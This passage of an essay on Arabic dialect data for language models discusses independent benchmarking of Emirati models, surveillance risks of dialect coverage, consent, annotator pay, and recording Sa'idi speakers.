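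A fair comparison of the two approaches would test Jais 3 and Falcon-Emirati on the same Emirati tasks, written by people who worked on neither model. The Technology Innovation Institute introduced its own Emirati benchmark, *Alyah*, in January 2026. A high score for Falcon-Emirati on *Alyah* would be weaker evidence than a high score on an independent test, because the same institute would have decided both what to teach the model and what to test.

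### What more coverage can cost speakers

Some people are safer when software cannot read what they write. Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they used their language to avoid moderation, and Arabic-speaking dissidents could use a poorly covered dialect in the same way. Zaghouani warns that tools for detecting harmful content or analysing public debate can also serve surveillance and censorship. A dataset that helps a platform stop deleting harmless Yemeni posts could also help the authorities search Yemeni posts for criticism.

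Documenting a dataset's intended uses, as Zaghouani recommends, makes misuse harder to excuse but will not stop a security service. Licences have the same weakness. The licence for the Moroccan collection that Alali and Issam used forbids commercial use, which may deter a company but not a government.

Restricting access to the data would protect speakers better, as would removing account names and precise locations. These measures also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the data cover the whole country, so the right balance between protection and outside checking depends on the task. A collection of recordings for a dictation app needs wide coverage and carries relatively little political risk. For a program that identifies political opinions, the danger to speakers may justify leaving their dialect out.

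#### Consent and pay

Most dialect text comes from public posts whose writers never agreed to its use. Zaghouani points out that people who post publicly may not expect researchers to collect and analyse what they wrote. The privacy risk can be greater in a dialect with few speakers, because an unusual word and the name of a town may be enough to identify someone.

Zaghouani's own work shows that people whose data is collected may never receive the promised benefit. Zaghouani knows of no clinical use that came from a 2018 collection of social media posts for detecting depression among young Arabic speakers. The people who wrote the posts bore a privacy risk and got no better care. Zaghouani now thinks mental-health projects should state before annotation begins what they will collect, how long they will keep it and when they will delete it. Dialect projects could reasonably do the same, and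 also state which product or service the speakers can expect in return.

A team that measures success by the number of labels it buys can appear to improve coverage by paying Yemenis less than Saudis. The dataset would then contain more Yemeni Arabic at the expense of the people it is supposed to help. The team can avoid this by setting fair rates before working out how many labels it can afford. It should also pay for training, proficiency tests and breaks from disturbing material, since annotators who earn only by the label have a reason to rush and to avoid skipping items.

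#### Recording people who avoid writing their dialect

Collecting more posts will not help much with a dialect whose speakers avoid writing it. A team that wants Sa'idi as people speak it will probably have to record conversations, which costs more and requires more of the speakers. The team has to find speakers, record them and transcribe speech that has no official spelling. A recording also reveals more about the speaker than a post does, because removing the name doesn't disguise the voice.

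People can talk differently when they are being recorded. A Sa'idi speaker who expects ridicule may switch towards Cairene with an interviewer from Cairo, and the team would then pay for Sa'idi but get speech closer to Cairene. Recording friends or relatives talking to each other, with a local person in charge, should reduce this. Other Sa'idi speakers could listen to a sample and judge whether people were talking as they normally would.

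A consent form in MSA may be hard to follow for people who left school early, so someone who speaks the dialect should explain aloud what the recordings are for, who may hear them and how to withdraw later. The team should also publish how many people refused. Without that number, nobody could tell whether a dialect has few recordings because developers ignored it or because its speakers did not want to be recorded.
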